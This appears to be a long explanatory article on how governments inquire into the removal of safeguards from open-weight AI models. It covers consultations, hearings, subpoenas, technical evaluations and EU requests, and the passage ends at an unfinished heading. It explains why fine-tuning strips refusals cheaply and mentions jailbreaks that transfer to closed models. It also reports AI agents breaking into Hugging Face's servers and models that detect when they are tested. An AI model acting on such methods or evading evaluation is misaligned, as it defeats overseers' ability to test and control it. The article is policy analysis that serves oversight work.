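# Government Inquiries into the Removal of Safeguards from Open-Weight AI Models

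## What does it mean to remove the safeguards from an open-weight model?

Developers of open-weight AI models publish them as files that anyone can download, run and alter. Many of these models are trained to refuse dangerous requests, such as for help with a bioweapon or a cyberattack, but anyone who has the files can undo that training and share the altered model. Since 2023, public bodies in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have gathered evidence from companies, researchers and civil society on how much harm this could do and what governments should do about it. Some have also run their own tests. These inquiries produce evidence and advice, but requiring a developer to act takes a law, a regulation or an order.

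### Weights and training

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. A large model has billions of them, and each sets the strength of one connection between the model's small processing units. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, explained in its 2024 report on open weights that training fixes these values and, with them, the model's behaviour.

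A developer sets a model's weights by running examples through it. When the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that later outputs improve. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages. In the first, pre-training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, for weeks or months. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal about chemistry, programming and other subjects people write about, but has not yet been trained to behave like an assistant.

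Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests during post-training. Much of post-training is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. A hospital, for example, might fine-tune a model on X-ray images. Safety training uses the same technique. People rate the model's answers, and the training rewards the kind they prefer. Developers also write trick requests, see which ones get through, and train the model to refuse those too.

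### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights. People use Claude or ChatGPT through a website or a programming interface, and the model runs on machines that the developer or a host controls. With an open-weight model, people get the file containing the weights. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News for *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that a model is like a helper that some companies let you take home, while others control your dealings with it.

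Open-weight models are usually not open source, though people often call them that. A fully open-source release includes the training code and data as well as the weights, under a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share the model for any purpose (experts still argue over which parts must be included). Meta's Llama models come with restrictive licences and without the training code, so most people in the field don't consider them open source. The distinction hardly matters for safeguard removal, because anyone can alter a model with only its weights.

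Developers have good reasons to publish weights. A clinic can run the model without sending patient data to another company, and speakers of a small language can adapt it to their own use. Some safety research requires the weights. People can also have legitimate reasons to want a model that refuses less. Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing models, used open-weight models to investigate after AI agents from OpenAI broke into its servers. CBS News reported that the guardrails on leading closed models had blocked the work because they misclassified it as an attack.

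### Safeguards in the model and around it

Some safeguards are built into a model's weights, and others are separate software or procedures used while the model runs. Downloading the weights provides only the first kind.

| Safeguard | Where it sits | After someone downloads the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving dangerous material out of the training data | In the weights | Remains, and can be hard to reverse |
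| Safety training | In the weights | Remains until someone alters the weights |
| Filters on requests and answers | Around the model | Work only if the new operator runs them |
| Monitoring for misuse | Around the model | The developer sees nothing |
| Account bans | Around the model | No effect, since nobody needs an account |

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models but does not regulate them, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that monitoring, filtering and banning all require control over access to the model, which the developer gives up by publishing the weights. Whoever runs a copy then has to supply the protections. Microsoft and NVIDIA warned businesses of this in a joint paper, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026).

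Developers sometimes publish a filter alongside the weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call such tools valuable but trivial for a user to disable. They help operators who want them, such as a company that builds a product on the model and wants to avoid embarrassment, but they don't constrain operators who don't want them.

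Cappos told CBS News that the safeguards on an open-weight model are "effectively meaningless". That is about right for safeguards around the model, at least against a determined person, but too strong for some of those in the weights. A model that never learned a dangerous subject has no hidden knowledge of it to uncover. AISI reported in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) that its researchers, working with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, had filtered harmful material out of a model's pre-training data. The filtering resisted hostile fine-tuning more than ten times as well as defences that developers add after training. But Casper and colleagues cite a study in which filtering did not work when researchers applied it to OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, and they doubt how well it can separate overlapping skills, such as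 attacking and defending computer systems.

### Why the refusal goes and the ability stays

Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model means altering a downloaded copy so that it no longer refuses requests. Casper and colleagues write that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pre-training and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. Safety training comes later and is a much smaller adjustment. It mostly changes how the model responds to a request and leaves in place the knowledge needed to answer it, so a model altered to stop refusing can still use that knowledge.

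A fair amount of evidence supports this picture. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reviews research on how shallow safety training is, including theoretical work on why further fine-tuning pulls a model back towards its pre-training behaviour, and treats deeper alignment as an unsolved problem. However, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of this literature, the experiments cover selected models and settings. The results are consistent with some refusal behaviour being separable from the rest of the model, but they do not show that safety as a whole is a filter added at the end.

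Removing a model's refusals doesn't give it new abilities, so a weak model stays weak. Fine-tuning a model on harmful material can add abilities it lacked, and inquiries need to distinguish this from simply removing refusals. Refusals can also be weakened by accident. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data unintentionally weakened a model's safety training.

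Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone who alters an open-weight model gets that work for free and has to change only the last, small part of it. NTIA judged that customising a model usually takes far less knowledge, money and computing than training one, and expected the gap to widen. AISI describes removing safeguards as quick and cheap.

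The very largest models are a partial exception. Tse and colleagues note that running and fine-tuning them still takes substantial computing power and expertise, so they expect the risk from these models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. This offers only limited protection, because once one such actor has altered a model, it can share the copy with people who could never have produced it.

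### Why nobody can recall a release

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but cannot take them back afterward. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI could stop offering the file, but the copies people had already downloaded would still work.

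Some developers give up control from the start. The French company Mistral AI published its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users pass pieces of a file directly to one another. NTIA used the case to show that removing a model from one website can achieve little. Takedowns still put off casual users, and AISI thinks that halting downloads or replacing a model with a safer version that people prefer can slow its spread. Fixes are also limited, since they reach only those who choose to install them.

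### How this differs from tricking a closed model

The safeguards on closed models can fail too. Users "jailbreak" these models by wording a request so that the model complies when it ought to refuse, and Bengio and colleagues say that developers still cannot fully prevent this. Some developers also let customers fine-tune closed models through the developer's own interface, and NTIA cites research in which this removed protections. The difference between closed and open-weight models lies in what the developer can do once the safeguards fail.

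In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company understood the reason to be a jailbreak of Fable 5, and played down what the jailbreak had revealed. Because Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everyone. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that they came back on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said stopped the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, the Free Press Journal reported.

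Every step of the order depended on Anthropic's control over access to its model. The developer of an open-weight model has no such control over copies on other people's machines, and cannot add a better filter to them. An altered copy also complies for as long as someone keeps the file, whereas a jailbreak may stop working at any time. But Anthropic's customers lost a tool for nearly three weeks through no fault of their own, and people want open weights in large part because no company or government can take the model away.

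Comparisons like this one underlie the term "marginal risk", which recurs throughout the inquiries. It means the risk a released model adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. NTIA organised its 2024 analysis around this concept. Bengio and colleagues caution that a series of releases can raise the total risk a great deal even if each adds only a little.

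### From release to someone else's server

Suppose a company has trained a model called Larch and plans to publish the weights. Until then, the company has full control of the model. It can retrain Larch without the most dangerous material, offer it only through its own website for a few months and watch how people use it, or let outside auditors try to strip the safeguards to see what an attacker would end up with. In August 2026, the Chinese developer Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A government that wanted to prevent a release, and had the legal power, would also have to act before the weights are published.

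The company then uploads Larch to Hugging Face. Either of them can still take the page down, but within hours there are copies on machines that neither can reach.

Someone who has downloaded Larch removes its safeguards. If they do this on their own hardware, the company that made Larch will not know, and possibly nobody else will either. If Larch is too large for their hardware, they have to rent chips from a data centre. The data centre's owner could refuse to rent to them, but only if the owner knew what they were doing.

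Next they upload the altered copy under a new name, which gives the hosting platform a second chance to act. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in November, in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, that Hugging Face had taken down a model its maker had marketed for cyberattacks. In July the site had hosted more than 6,500 models with labels advertising that their guardrails were gone, and many were still there.

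Finally, a stranger in another country puts the altered Larch on a server. That stranger may be a business that rents out access to models, in which case it can filter requests, keep logs and ban customers, much as the developer of a closed model would. It may be a firm that doesn't know its copy has been altered. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise firms to check a file's cryptographic signature, a kind of digital seal, against the original publisher's, Help Net Security reports. Or it may be someone who owns the server and picked this copy because it refuses nothing. In that case, no one who handled Larch earlier can intervene, and the remaining obstacles have little to do with the model, such as a DNA supplier that screens its orders or a software company that has already patched the security flaw.

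## What kinds of inquiry can a public body open?

The people who know the most about safeguard removal mostly work outside government. Developers know what their pre-release tests found, hosting sites can count the altered copies they carry, and some researchers have removed safeguards themselves. A public body has six main ways to get this evidence. It can consult the public, hold a parliamentary inquiry, mount a congressional investigation, test models itself, order a company to hand over information, or commission an expert report with other governments. Some of these carry legal force, and others rely entirely on voluntary cooperation.

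### Requests for comment

A US agency can ask the public about any subject within its duties by publishing a request for comment or a request for information. The two work in much the same way, and anyone may answer. In January 2026, for example, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models within the US standards agency NIST, issued a request about the security of AI agents, meaning AI systems that plan and take actions on their own. The request was not about open weights. CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

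An agency needs a mandate to open an inquiry. Sometimes the president orders one, as President Biden did when he directed NTIA to consult on open weights. CAISI instead relied on NIST's standing powers to issue its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). The request cites laws that have NIST compile data and support research on AI systems, including their resistance to attack.

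Officials then draft the questions, and their scope affects what evidence people can easily submit. CAISI asked 24 questions, grouped under threats to agents, security practices, ways of assessing security, controls on where agents operate, and other matters such as research priorities. It marked nine of them for respondents with little time. It also said it did not want feedback on certain topics, including the misuse of agents for cyberattacks. Open models came up in only one sub-question, about whether the documentation available to firms that build on a model differs between open-source and closed-source models. There was no obvious place to submit evidence on safeguard removal.

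The notice appeared on January 8 in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and NIST publicised it four days later in *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*. People had 60 days, until March 9, to comment, and NIST warned that it might not consider late comments. They had to comment through a government website, under docket number NIST-2025-0035. A docket is the public file of a proceeding, and NIST promised to post every relevant comment there "without change or redaction", so anyone can check the agency's account of the comments against the originals.

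Agencies sometimes hold meetings alongside the written comments, which lets officials ask follow-up questions. CAISI scheduled no meetings in its notice, but it named an adviser whom people could contact with questions.

After the deadline, officials read and sort the comments. An agency that proposes a regulation must respond to the significant points people raise, but a request for comment creates no such duty. The comments come from people who saw the notice, had time to write and usually had something at stake, so they do not measure public opinion as a poll would. Fifty letters making the same point may be the result of one well-organised campaign.

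Some consultations end in a published report, as NTIA's did. CAISI told commenters only that their answers might inform its evaluations and technical guidelines, which would be voluntary according to its announcement. No one has to respond to a consultation or answer under oath, so a company can describe its safeguards in general terms and omit any tests they failed.

### Parliamentary committees

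British government departments publish calls for evidence, which work much like a US request for comment. Parliamentary committees issue them too, and can then question people in person. House of Commons select committees, made up of MPs from different parties, choose their own subjects within the area they cover, so they can open an inquiry that ministers don't want.

The House of Commons' *Guidance for giving written or oral evidence* (2022) describes the usual course of a committee inquiry. The committee publishes its questions and a deadline, and anyone can reply. It asks for short, original submissions that draw on the writer's own knowledge. Staff may also approach people directly. Members then pick witnesses, often because a submission interested them or to fill a gap in the written evidence. Witnesses generally sit in panels and answer questions for up to two hours, without slides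 and usually without an opening statement. Parliament broadcasts the session and publishes a transcript a few days later.

The main advantage of a hearing over written comments is that MPs can question witnesses. If a company says only that it tests its models thoroughly, an MP can ask what happened when the testers altered the weights, and ask again if the answer is vague.

Almost all select committees can order people to attend and to produce documents, and can take evidence on oath, which exposes a witness who lies to prosecution for perjury. They rarely use either power and normally invite people instead. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) accompanied letters inviting the four companies to a session on AI security that October. One of the committee's published sample questions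 was whether companies would accept mandatory reporting of serious incidents, including cases where someone gets round a model's safeguards.

Parliamentary committees can struggle to enforce a summons. If a witness defies a committee's order, the committee can ask the whole House to issue one, as Solicitors Journal's *Corporate witnesses and the risks of refusal* explains. *Will they come when you do call for them?* recounts how Dominic Cummings, the former campaign director of Vote Leave, refused a summons from a committee investigating fake news. He still did not appear after the Commons ordered him to cooperate, and his only punishment was a formal admonishment from MPs. The MPs who later reviewed the problem concluded that Parliament should make it a crime to refuse a valid summons, according to PoliticsHome's *It is time to give select committees more teeth*. Companies with no one in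 Britain are even harder to compel, and most leading AI developers are American or Chinese.

An inquiry usually ends with a report and recommendations, though a committee may just publish the evidence or write a letter. It cannot make anyone act, and ministers can reject every recommendation. By convention, the government replies formally within two months, and the committee publishes the reply.

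### Congressional investigations

Committees of the US Congress have stronger powers, but their typical investigation also consists mostly of informal contacts between staff and voluntary requests for documents and briefings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026). A committee must stay within its jurisdiction and have a legislative purpose, but it can investigate private companies as well as government agencies.

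Many committees can take depositions, which are private interviews under oath, where lying is a crime. A committee's lawyers can conduct them without any member present. Witnesses may speak more freely than they would on television, and staff find out who is worth calling to a public hearing.

If someone refuses to cooperate, the committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents. In the House, most committee chairs can issue one alone, usually after notifying or consulting the senior member from the other party. In the Senate, only the homeland security committee and its investigations subcommittee let their chairs do so without the consent of their counterpart from the other party.

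A company generally cannot challenge a congressional subpoena in court before Congress tries to enforce it. It has to refuse, risk being held in contempt, and raise its objections later. Congress can then refer the refusal to the Justice Department as criminal contempt, which carries up to a year in prison, or sue for a court order. Only the executive branch can prosecute, and a conviction punishes the witness but may not produce the documents, which a successful lawsuit generally does. Sometimes the threat of contempt is enough. During an investigation of the White House travel office in the 1990s, Congress received disputed documents on the day the House was due to vote on contempt.

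The Supreme Court defended the subpoena power of congressional committees in 1927 on the ground that volunteered information "is not always accurate or complete". The same criticism applies to requests for comment. But a subpoena helps only if the committee knows what to ask for, and the majority party usually decides whether to issue one. The committee may produce a report, a bill or a set of transcripts, or it may drop the matter, and no convention obliges the government to reply.

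### Technical evaluations

Some questions are better answered by testing the model than by asking its developer. If a government wants to know whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, its scientists can test it on a simulated network. CAISI does this work in the United States, and AISI does it in Britain. They typically use benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks, and compare the model's results with those of other models. AISI has used 70 separate cyber tasks and a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

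Open-weight models are convenient to test because a government can download them without asking. But the largest need a lot of hardware, and Hansen reported in *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews* that CAISI has looked for companies that could quickly set up newly released models on its behalf. Testing can be fast. Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and by July 8 CAISI had completed *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on the model's abilities and safeguards. Later that month, CAISI (2026) and AISI jointly published a preliminary assessment of the cyber capabilities of another model, Kimi K3.

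Testers of closed models have usually depended on the developer's consent. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to test models before release. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, and that developers often supplied versions with some or all of the safeguards removed. This lets testers measure what a model can do separately from what it refuses to do. It also makes comparison with open-weight models fairer, since anyone can remove their safeguards.

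Developers do not always consent. In the same month, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that the European Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model but had not yet gotten access. OpenAI had offered the Commission access to one of its models without being asked.

Governments also decide how much the public sees. In June 2026, US officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI kept testing and was publishing again by July.

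### Compulsory requests from a regulator

A regulator can require a company to answer requests for information. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission has this power over providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. Mätzler reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent the first requests in August 2026.

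*Article 91* of the EU AI Act sets out the procedure for requesting information from a company. The AI Office may start with what the Act calls a structured dialogue. A formal request must then state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a wrong, incomplete or misleading answer. The company must supply the information. Its lawyers can reply for it, but it remains responsible for what they send. Under *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

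If the company's answers are not enough to judge whether it is complying, the AI Office can evaluate the model. *Article 92* of the EU AI Act allows the Commission to appoint independent experts and to request access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. The Office can also evaluate the most powerful models to investigate systemic risks, meaning dangers large enough to affect the EU as a whole. From August 2026 the Commission could fine a company that refused access, so it no longer depended on voluntary cooperation.

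The European Commission can use Article 91 only on a model's provider, mainly to check whether the provider is obeying the Act. It cannot use the article to question an independent researcher who has studied altered models, or to ask a company what the law ought to be. An inquiry results in a finding about one company, which can lead to a fine. Under Article 93, the Commission can also ask a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model.

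### Expert reports for several governments

Governments can also jointly ask scientists to review the evidence. The main example is the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of Britain's 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. More than 100 experts from over 30 countries produced the 2026 edition, with backing from the OECD, the EU and the United Nations, according to IBM.

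The writers have no power to demand anything. They work mainly from published research, and outside reviewers, including some from industry such as IBM researcher Kush Varshney, comment on their drafts. The report sets out what is known and where experts disagree, and leaves policy choices to governments.

An international expert report is hard to dismiss as the work of one government or company, and it saves smaller countries from assembling the expertise themselves. But its writers can review only what others have disclosed. If a developer has tested how easily its safeguards can be removed and kept the results private, the writers may never learn of them. Models also change faster than a large group of experts can agree on a text.

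### Trade secrets and dangerous evidence

The most convincing way to prove that someone can remove a model's safeguards is to explain exactly how, but that would also help people do it. Companies have their own reasons to withhold information, since rivals want to learn their training methods and failed tests might alarm customers.

Sensitive information is hardest to handle in a public docket. NIST told commenters to leave out anything they did not want posted, but it also asked which disclosures could create new vulnerabilities, and a good answer to that might have been unsafe to publish. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by reporting how long an attack took, what it cost and what the model did afterwards, without giving the method, but officials then have to take more on trust.

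Select committees have more discretion over what they publish. They put most evidence online permanently, but people can ask for anonymity or for the committee to read a submission without publishing it, and the committee decides whether to agree. It can also redact sensitive passages, hear a witness in private, and withhold classified or commercially confidential material. Leaking its unpublished papers is a contempt of the House. The Commons can refuse freedom-of-information requests for those papers if the Speaker certifies the exemption, according to the UK Parliament's *Privilege, confidentiality and FOI for select committees*.

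Witnesses have legal protection too. No one can sue or prosecute them for evidence they formally give to a committee. This could matter a good deal to a former AI company employee who has signed a confidentiality agreement. The protection does not cover what a witness tells a journalist afterwards, or a submission the witness publishes before the committee does.

House and Senate committees can take evidence in closed session and normally release it only if a majority votes to do so. The majority can therefore make public any secrets a company disclosed in that session.

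Government testers can publish a model's scores without the tasks or the answers. CAISI's agreements also allow for tests in classified settings, and CAISI specified in its notice seeking companies that could host open-weight models that they should not retain data from the tests. Keeping the questions secret also helps prevent inflated scores, since models can learn widely circulated tests. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which built a chemistry benchmark with CAISI, gave FedScoop this reason for withholding the benchmark's questions.

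The European Commission says companies submit documents through EU SEND, a secure platform that protects their confidentiality. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* noted that the Commission did not publicly identify the companies that received its first safety requests. A compulsory request may get fuller answers than any other kind of inquiry, but outsiders see very little of them. The international experts mostly avoid this problem by relying on published work, but they miss whatever is too valuable or too dangerous to publish.

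| Form | Who can open it | Must anyone answer? | How evidence is taken | What the public sees | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US request for comment | A federal agency, on its own authority or on orders | No | Written comments, sometimes meetings | The notice and the comments | A report, guidelines or nothing further |
| UK select committee inquiry | A committee of MPs, within its remit | Rarely; it can summon people, but enforcement is weak | Written submissions and hearings | Most submissions, transcripts, the report and the government's reply | Recommendations |
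| Congressional investigation | A committee, within its jurisdiction | Yes, if it issues a valid subpoena and no privilege applies | Voluntary requests, depositions, hearings, subpoenas | Public hearings, and whatever else the committee releases | A report, a bill or nothing further |
| Technical evaluation | A government testing body | Not for open weights; access to closed models usually rests on consent | Tests on the model | Scores and a summary, if the government allows it | Findings on abilities and safeguards |
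| EU compulsory request | The European Commission | Yes, the model's provider, or it risks a fine | Documents and written answers, then evaluation if needed | Very little | A finding on one company, possibly a fine or further measures |
| International expert report | Several governments together | No | Review of published research | The full report | A shared account of the evidence |

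## What did the US consultation of 2024 ask and conclude?

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a long list of instructions to federal agencies about AI. In a short section on open weights, he wrote that publishing the weights of a powerful model could greatly help innovation but also carried "substantial security risks, such as the removal of safeguards within the model". He gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and send him a report with recommendations.

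NTIA ran the consultation. The order (Federal Register, 2023) required it to cover the risks of people fine-tuning open-weight models or removing their safeguards, the benefits for research and innovation, and possible voluntary, regulatory or international ways to manage both. The 270-day deadline was July 26, 2024, and NTIA published its report on July 30. It advised the government not to restrict open weights for now, but to monitor the risks closely and prepare to act.

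### Which models the order covered

Biden's order applied to what it called dual-use foundation models. To qualify, a model had to be trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, which means learning from raw material without people labelling each example. It needed at least tens of billions of parameters (roughly, weights) and had to be useful in a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety, or be easy to modify so that it did. The order gave three examples of such tasks:

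- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting security flaws
- escaping human control or oversight through deception.

According to the Federal Register, a model met the definition even if its developer had added technical safeguards to stop people from using its dangerous abilities.

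The size requirement became outdated. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) treated models with fewer than 10 billion parameters as outside the definition. Meta's Llama 3 8B, which came out after the order and has about 8 billion parameters, beat the company's older Llama 2 70B on a number of benchmarks, but only the older model was large enough to count. Many image generators were also too small, including some that people were already using to cause serious harm.

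Biden's order required companies building dual-use foundation models to report safety test results to the government, but its section on open weights placed no requirements on developers.

### What NTIA asked

NTIA published its request for comment on February 26, 2024, and accepted replies until March 27. The notice in the Federal Register (2024) contained nine numbered questions, most of them divided into parts, and respondents did not have to answer them all.

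| Question | Subject | Example of what NTIA wanted to know |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The meaning of "open" and "widely available" | How long open models take to catch up with closed ones |
| 2 | Risks compared with closed models | Whether governments or others could use open weights to threaten security in new ways |
| 3 | Benefits | What open weights do for competition and research |
| 4 | Other parts of a model | Whether publishing these too would change the risks |
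| 5 | Safety and technical issues | Which tests help determine the risks of a release |
| 6 | Law and business | How licence terms affect competition and risk |
| 7 | Ways to manage the risks | Whether hosting sites should carry models that fail safety standards |
| 8 | Planning for an uncertain future | Whether the computing power used in training is a useful threshold |
| 9 | Anything else | Which other issues or technologies NTIA should consider |

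NTIA came closest to asking about safeguard removal in Question 5. It asked whether there were effective ways to reduce security risks once a model's weights were public, and what "the prospects for developing effective safeguards in the future" were. It also asked whether there were ways to "regain control over" weights that had already spread, and how much those methods cost and how reliable they were. It did not ask outright how easily people could remove a model's safeguards, or what they had done with the altered copies, although Biden had named safeguard removal in his order.

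NTIA received 332 comments, and it had started talking to people before it issued the request. Its head, Alan Davidson, delivered the *Remarks of Assistant Secretary Alan Davidson on Open Artificial Intelligence Models* (2023) on December 13, 2023, at an event hosted by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group. The following March, six days before the comment deadline, he delivered *National Security and Open Weight Models* (2024) at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

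Officials also held smaller meetings. The Open Source Initiative's *NTIA engages civil society on questions of open foundation models for AI* describes a two-hour listening session for non-profits. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo held a separate meeting on open models. The Department of Commerce (2024) listed Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI among the attendees, along with research and civil-society groups such as RAND and Upturn.

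NTIA based its findings in large part on these comments and conversations, supplemented by published research.

### What NTIA accepted about safeguard removal

NTIA did not dispute that people can remove an open-weight model's safeguards. It cited Gade and colleagues (2023), who removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200 without hurting the model's performance. It also accepted that altered copies can spread unseen and that nobody can feasibly reverse a release.

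NTIA acknowledged that closed models' safeguards can fail too, but developers of these models have defences, such as screening requests and adding safety examples when a customer fine-tunes the model. NTIA found that these defences do not work reliably once people have the weights. It thought developers might be able to reduce a model's dangerous knowledge before release, but said that researchers understood little about how well different safeguards work.

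Open weights can also make closed models less safe. People can experiment freely on a model they have downloaded, and the attacks they find sometimes work on closed models. NTIA gave the example of a jailbreak for Llama 2 that also worked on GPT-4 and Claude. NTIA also counted such experiments as a benefit because they help researchers find and fix weaknesses.

None of this was yet a case for restricting the weights. A study like Gade and colleagues' shows that someone can cheaply make a model answer dangerous requests, but not how much the answers help or whether the person could have got the same help elsewhere.

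### Marginal risk

To deal with that problem, NTIA looked at marginal risk. It drew on Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, who had argued that earlier studies of open models disagreed partly because each had analysed only some of the steps needed to judge the risk. The proceedings of a 2024 meeting at Columbia University, *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), list the six steps that Kapoor and colleagues proposed:

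1. Specify the threat: who would do what, and how.
2. Work out how large the risk is without open models.
3. Look at the defences that already exist.
4. Give evidence of how much an open release would add to the risk.
5. Consider how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues found that the evidence of marginal risk was weak for several kinds of misuse. They called for better measurements and expected the risk to change as models and defences improved.

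NTIA set three conditions for counting a risk as marginal:

- The risk is greater when a model's weights are public than when they are not.
- It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from AI models that fall outside the order's definition.
- It comes from future releases, over and above the models people can already download. This condition matters mainly for proposals to restrict weights, since a restriction does most good before a model is out.

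NTIA took this approach to treat technologies fairly. It saw no justification for stricter rules on open weights alone if a closed model or a search engine poses much the same balance of risks and benefits. Most commenters who addressed the point agreed, including Meta and the Center for Democracy & Technology. NTIA added that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to release another.

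### High absolute risk and low marginal risk

This example uses invented numbers and Larch, the imaginary model from earlier. In it, 1,000 criminals a year try to break into the networks of small businesses.

| What the criminals can use | Successful break-ins a year (invented) |
|---|---|
| Search engines and ordinary hacking tools | 60 |
| The same, plus closed models | 80 |
| The same, plus open-weight models already released | 95 |
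| The same, plus Larch with its safeguards removed | 100 |

Suppose too that criminals would commit 100 break-ins a year with the altered Larch even if no other AI model existed. If each break-in costs the victim $200,000, Larch's absolute risk is $20 million of damage a year, and anyone who tested it on its own would reasonably call it dangerous.

But criminals would have carried out 95 of those break-ins without Larch. Releasing it adds the other five, which cause $1 million of damage a year. The marginal risk is therefore a twentieth of the absolute risk, even though both figures are for the same model.

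The answer depends heavily on the baseline. Larch adds 40 break-ins compared with search engines and ordinary tools, 20 when the baseline also includes closed models, and five when it includes the open models already available as well. If Larch had come out before those open models, its marginal risk would have been 20 break-ins, so the same file can look four times as dangerous if its developer publishes it earlier.

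A low marginal risk can still be too high if the harm is severe. Five extra break-ins to office networks may be acceptable in return for a useful model, but five extra epidemics would not be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small additions also accumulate. For example, ten releases that each add five break-ins raise the total by 50.

A comparison made on release day can also go out of date. Tse and colleagues point out that stronger reasoning makes misuse more practical if a model is still easy to jailbreak, as with the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. They add that leading models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, which makes pre-release tests harder to trust. They propose setting triggers in advance for repeating the comparison.

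These are good reasons to calculate marginal risk carefully and more than once, but I would still keep the concept, because without it a government could ban a model and prevent almost no harm. NTIA's difficulty was more basic, because even one column like the one above requires measurements of how well people do with each set of tools, and very few existed in 2024.

### Weapons, cyberattacks and abusive images

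NTIA's *Public Safety* chapter applies this reasoning to two dangers. On chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, NTIA accepted that open weights could reach people who could neither build a model nor jailbreak one, and that these people could fine-tune the model on specialist data and share the result without the developer knowing. But it judged that no model available in mid-2024, open or closed, gave more help with such weapons than people could already find on the internet. It thought future models might, especially if they reasoned better or learned from confidential data.

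NTIA also questioned how much an attacker could do with information alone, since they would still have to get materials, use laboratory equipment and avoid the police. It could not tell how much easier it would be to alter an open model for this purpose than to jailbreak a future closed one, or how the difference would vary with the attacker's skill.

NTIA thought that altering an open model might be more practical for cyberattacks than defeating a closed model's safeguards. It cited a report that Llama 2 may have helped attackers steal employees' login details. But free hacking tools had been spreading for years, and hackers who were happy with their methods might not change them. NTIA expected the largest near-term effect to be on phishing and similar tricks, and called the marginal risk uncertain.

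NTIA's firmest finding of harm was that people were already using open models to make realistic child sexual abuse material and sexual images of real people without their consent. A closed model's provider can block many such requests, but someone with an open model's weights can fine-tune it on a set of pictures and produce as many images as they like. NTIA concluded that open models had increased the risk compared with closed models and older technology, and that the volume of images could overwhelm the police and online platforms.

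NTIA considered this marginal risk real and present, but most of the models that created it were too small to count as dual-use foundation models. Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of NTIA's main examples, has 860 million parameters, less than a tenth of NTIA's minimum of 10 billion. Restricting the models that Biden had asked about would therefore have done little to stop the harm for which the evidence was best.

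### The benefits on the other side

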